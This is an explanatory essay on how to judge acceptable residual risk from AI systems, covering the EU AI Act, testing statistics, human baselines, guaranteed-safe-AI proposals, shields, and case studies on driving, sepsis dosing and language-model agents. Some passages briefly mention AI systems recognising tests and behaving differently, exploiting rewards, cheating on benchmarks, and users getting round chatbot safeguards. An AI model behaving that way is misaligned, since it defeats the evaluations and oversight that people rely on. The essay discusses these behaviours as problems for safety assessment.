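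The Article does not define "acceptable" either. The Commission's original proposal required that "any" residual risk be judged acceptable, an approach that *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called unworkable. It recommended also considering reasonableness, costs and benefits, and giving stakeholders more say. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act's core terms in light of ALARP and the principles of precaution and proportionality.

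Providers do not have to comply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems have to comply by 2 August 2030.

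Article 9 will not apply directly to some products. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves cars and aircraft to their own sector laws. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery, which includes warehouse robots, into the same group. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

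### Three billion hours

A threshold is only useful if tests can show that a system meets it. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean trials, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is why 300 clean inspections supported a rate below 1%. The same rule works for hours or miles.

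Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running day and night. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, and Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in 2016.

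Take one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. A car would need 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. The test is also unfair to good cars:

| True death rate of the car | Expected deaths in 300 million miles | Chance of passing with no death |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth | 0.3 | 74% |
| A hundredth | 0.03 | 97% |

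A car that would halve the number of deaths therefore fails this test nearly four times in five. One death during the test raises the requirement from 300 million miles to about 470 million. The result also applies only to the software version that drove the miles. If a company updates its cars every month and the fleet covers 5 million miles in that time, those miles are enough to show only that each version's death rate is below 60 times the human rate.

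Testers of self-driving cars can count injuries instead of deaths, since injuries are dozens of times as common. Injuries are a reasonable proxy for deaths as long as nobody trains the car to reduce minor injuries at the expense of everything else.

Another way to reach very low failure rates is to combine parts that fail independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that detects objects with different kinds of sensor. If each of two sensors fails in at most one hour in 31,600, and the failures are independent, they fail together in about one hour in a billion. Testing each sensor to its required rate takes about 95,000 hours, while testing the joint rate directly would take about three billion. But if 1% of one sensor's failures also disable the other, say in heavy fog, the joint rate is about 300 times higher than the target.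 To rule this out by testing, engineers would have to look for joint failures, which are as rare as the crashes they want to exclude.

Every such calculation assumes that the test resembles real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million safe miles may stop being good evidence once human drivers get used to driverless cars and drive more aggressively around them. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, in which case trials without failures would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

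### Accepting the risk when the system beats the human baseline

Some people would allow a system once tests show that it does less harm than the people it replaces. They see the lack of a formal objective as no special objection to a machine, because people are licensed without one. Lorry drivers get a licence after an examiner watches them drive for a while and checks a few rules, and doctors get theirs without a formal definition of good treatment. Delay can also lead to deaths. If driverless cars would halve the deaths in a country where 1,000 people die on the roads each year, every year of delay would mean 500 avoidable deaths.

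Applying this position takes only a measure of harm for the system and the same measure for humans doing the same task, so the true objective need not be specified. The use of traffic statistics as an acceptance criterion in ISO 21448 follows this reasoning, and the warehouse inspector would follow it by comparing the robot's accidents with the cart driver's.

Comparing average death rates hides who gains and who loses. Suppose a driverless car has half the average death rate, and a sober, attentive driver has a third of the average. Switching to the car would raise that driver's risk by half, although deaths would fall overall.

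A better objection is that people and trained policies make mistakes for different reasons. Human drivers use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions, and they don't spend millions of practice runs looking for whatever those instructions allow, which is close to what training does. People's mistakes are also less uniform than machines'. When one cart driver misjudges a corner, the other drivers don't all misjudge it the same day, but a company that installs one policy in fifty warehouses puts the same faults in all of them. The human accident record covers the human kind of error, so a policy with the same average accident rate doesn't necessarily have the same chance of many accidents in one day.

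### Refusing without a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in safety, and that experimental tests alone cannot provide it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its public release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade as theoretical understanding deepened.

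Their alternative is "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world and how uncertain that description is.
- A safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

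The specification should include limits on risk that society has set, ideally through collective deliberation. It also has to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely. A robot that never enters the zone has fully satisfied G ¬zone and gains nothing by going further, while a return can nearly always be increased a little. The bound is meant to relieve the pressure to keep optimising, and so address the worry that a strong optimiser will find whatever gap the designer left.

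The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a shift of 28,800 steps, this lower bound is about 97% if ε is 1 in a million, but only about 6% if ε is 1 in 10,000.

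Critics think this just relocates the difficulty. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that somebody still has to convince people that the world model matches the world, and would prefer developers to spend their time listing threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also says that neural networks are far too large for formal tools, and that one proposal, to require DNA-synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

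*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be imprecise and still sound. A model that predicts only "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" is useful if that is always true. A DNA checker could reject every sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell, without simulating a body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The paper also argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that Guaranteed Safe AI writes them down.

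Both sides have a point, and the pedestrian on the pavement shows how they fit together. Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian one metre from its path could step out at 2 metres per second. The pedestrian needs half a second to reach the path. To be certain of avoiding a collision, the car must always be able either to stop first or to have passed by then, and this holds only if its speed v satisfies

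v²/(2 × 8) ≤ 0.5 × v, and so v ≤ 8 metres per second

That is 29 km/h, ignoring reaction time and the car's length. A sound model therefore exists, but a car that followed it would drive slowly past every pedestrian standing near the kerb. People drive faster because they expect pedestrians to stay put. A guarantee that allows normal traffic has to include this statistical judgement, so its quality depends on the data behind the judgement.

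Learned world models might supply better data, but Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that accurate prediction does not show that they are safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic one that software can verify. It presents this as a vision and cites early results, such as learned models whose error can be measured.

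Computer-checked proofs have become easier to produce since 2024, which has strengthened the verifier but done little to improve the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the specification can fail in the same way as a proxy reward.

### Formal limits for the worst harms only

A third group asks for formal specifications only where the harm is grave and people can define it exactly, and leaves the rest to rewards, testing and supervision. In response to criticism, advocates of guarantees have moved some way towards this view. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the aim as specifying which situations a system must never enter, not capturing all human preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest that driverless cars follow a rulebook in ordinary scenarios, and that a backup system follow a smaller core of safety rules in all others.

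The reply describes a design like the warehouse shield, in which a capable but opaque controller runs the system and a simple one that engineers understand serves as a backup. Before each step, a checker determines whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes constraints on an expected total, on the probability of exceeding a total, and on every step. An average limit of 0.01 zone entries per run would allow ten entries in one run out of a thousand if the other runs had none. An average limit may suit battery use, but for workers' safety the designer would want a limit on every step.

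According to the same review, an agent "cannot be safe" if its objective differs from the true one, however good the algorithm. The review's definition of safe reinforcement learning therefore includes the right reward as well as constraints and a way for people to intervene. By that definition, nobody could certify the warehouse robot, because the true objective isn't written down. Under the hard-limits position, a weaker guarantee is enough. A robot with a poor reward and a working shield can't drive into the zone, though it can still annoy people, crush parcels and block the aisle.

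A shield enforces only the limits written into it. If it blocks the robot's short cut, the next-best route may run past a fire exit, where the formula doesn't forbid parking. The shortest permitted route also often follows the edge of the forbidden zone, so a position error of 10 centimetres, which hardly mattered on the longer route, now matters on every run. Engineers can widen the zone by a margin, but only if they expect the problem.

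### Driving

Driving suits the baseline position better than most uses because crashes are visible, authorities count them, and human drivers have a long record. The arithmetic above shows that a large fleet can establish its injury rate fairly quickly but its death rate only slowly. The evidence is weakest for rare events that would affect many cars at once, such as a software update that makes them misread a new road marking.

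Hard limits help with those events. Engineers can write down rules such as keeping a safe following distance and not entering a junction on red, and a separate program can enforce them as long as the cameras recognise the red light. Proving the whole system safe before accepting it would require modelling every road user, and the pedestrian example shows how much speed the car would lose. The case for accepting a car that does better than people on ordinary crashes is therefore strong, though it would be weaker if a company put the same software in every car in a country on the same day.

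### Treating sepsis from hospital records

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. Researchers have therefore trained policies on intensive-care records to recommend a dose every few hours, with a reward for survival. Survival seems closer to the true objective than most rewards are, but it leaves out disability and the patient's own wishes. Some designers also reward better laboratory results during treatment, which are themselves proxies.

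Researchers can't let a half-trained policy treat patients, so they estimate its results from old records. One method keeps only the patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unlikely. If a stay involves ten decisions and doctors have an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the policy on each, only about one patient in 1,024 receives the policy's treatment throughout. An estimate from 10,000 records then rests on about ten people, and one more death among them raises the estimated death rate by about ten percentage points.

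The records can also be misleading. A doctor may give a strong drug to patients who look grey and confused without recording those signs. In the data, the drug is then associated with death, and the policy learns to withhold it from the patients who need it most. Weighting the data cannot correct for signs that were never recorded.

The baseline position therefore needs a randomised trial here. Researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%. A trial that large is possible, and medicine already has ethics committees and consent rules for it. The guarantee position has much less to offer, because the worked example of a diagnosis agent in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for "a model of the human body", and nobody has one detailed enough for a proof.

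Hard limits are easy to write as maximum doses and maximum changes between doses. They stop the most extreme errors, but a policy that wrongly withholds a drug stays within every maximum. The best protection against that is a doctor who can reject each recommendation, as long as the doctor does not start accepting them all out of habit. A hospital could reasonably use a learned dosing policy as advice within dose limits, start a trial, and not let the policy act alone until the trial ends.

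### Language-model agents

There is no natural baseline for judging the risk of a general-purpose agent that reads files, writes code and sends messages. A company can compare the agent with its own staff on one narrow job, but the agent may do thousands of different jobs for people who have no connection to each other. Rates of cheating on benchmarks vary too much between tasks to serve as a baseline either.

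Developers' own evidence is often hard to use for a decision. For example, OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model gave no rates, and halving a failure rate of one in ten thousand calls for a different decision from halving a rate of one in ten. Scale makes this worse. If customers give an agent 100 million tasks a day, one serious failure per million tasks means 100 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need three million runs without a serious failure, all reliably checked.

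Some developers assess what a model could do instead of specifying what it should do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 AI Safety Levels, which tie precautions to dangerous capabilities, such as being able to give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. This is a workable way to decide how worried to be without specifying good behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the precautions are enough.

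Defenders of formal guarantees concede that chatbots are a poor fit, because language is too open for a formal definition of safety. They see better uses in power grids, supply chains and verified software. Limits on an agent's surroundings, by contrast, can be exact. The operating system can enforce rules such as "may write only to this folder" and "may connect only to these addresses" whatever the agent is trying to do. An enforced limit on outgoing connections directly addresses break-ins like the one in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. But such limits don't stop an agent that is allowed to send e-mail from sending a false one.

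Whether to accept the risk therefore depends mainly on hard limits on the agent, and those limits have to be tight. Where an agent needs broad access to something that people cannot restore, such as the controls of a power station, neither a baseline nor a formal specification of its behaviour is available, and refusing to deploy it is the most defensible answer for now.

### Reversibility, baselines, monitoring and consent

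| | Driving | Sepsis doses | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo or stop the harm? | No death is reversible, but the operator can withdraw the software | A doctor can reject a dose before giving it | Sometimes, but nobody can recall leaked data |
| Is there a measurable baseline? | Yes, crashes per mile | Yes, through a randomised trial | Only for narrow tasks |
| Does monitoring reveal failures? | Mostly, since crashes are visible | Deaths are recorded, but their causes are often unclear | Often not, since a failure can look like success |
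| Who bears the harm, and did they agree? | Passengers agree, pedestrians don't | The patient, who may be too ill to ask | Users agree, third parties don't |

People who disagree about deployment often agree on the failure rate but differ on questions such as whether the harm is reversible. Reversibility matters because it makes a gradual release possible. If a company starts with 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles in a year, they cover 5 million miles. Even at ten times the human death rate, the expected toll is about half a death, and the company learns a great deal before it adds more cars. Gradual release doesn't help if a single failure would be the whole disaster. The baseline position is persuasive for harms that a gradual release can limit, and the guarantee position for harms that it can't, so people who hold these positions disagree partly about which kind of harm a given system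 can cause.

Monitoring works only if failures are visible. An inspector who relies on it should ask how long a fault could go unnoticed and how much damage it would do in that time. When the robot strays through a blind spot in the zone sensors, the fault could go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

Consent is the hardest issue to settle with numbers. The managers gain from faster deliveries while the workers in the zone bear the risk, so a comparison of total costs and benefits can approve a risk that the workers would refuse. ALARP and traffic averages do not address this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to set the limits through collective deliberation, while UL 4600 does not cover the ethics of release. An easy first step for the warehouse is to ask the workers whether they accept the risk before the robot arrives.

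### Reward Reports

Whoever accepts the risk today will probably not be there when conditions change. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a form of documentation to address this problem, the Reward Report, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops it. A Reward Report describes what a system optimises, and the system's developers update the report while the system is in use. Earlier proposals covered documentation of data sets and models, and Reward Reports extend this to the reward function.

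*Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, published on Interconnects by one of the proposal's developers, summarises the design choices behind the main risks. The time horizon can let an agent push bad consequences beyond the period it counts, as a low γ did in the warehouse. The agent can also exploit the reward. Removing information from the agent's view changes what the reward means for it, and several learning systems in one place can change each other's surroundings. The report should cover all of these risks and how the system affects things outside its own task.

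The long-term aim is to certify reinforcement learning systems for particular domains. Until then, reward reports would give regulators a written record. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* names trade regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission as one audience, and suggests that NIST's risk-management framework could refer to the reports.

A Reward Report is not a specification, so an inspector cannot check a policy against it. Developers may also leave out the assumption that matters, since they can only write down the ones they notice. But a report would have helped the engineer who found 20, −1 and −10 in the code two years later, even if it had only said, "We chose the zone penalty for layout A; recalculate it if the safe route ever exceeds 13 steps." The manager who wants to move the shelves could read that line, count the steps and call the engineer before moving them.
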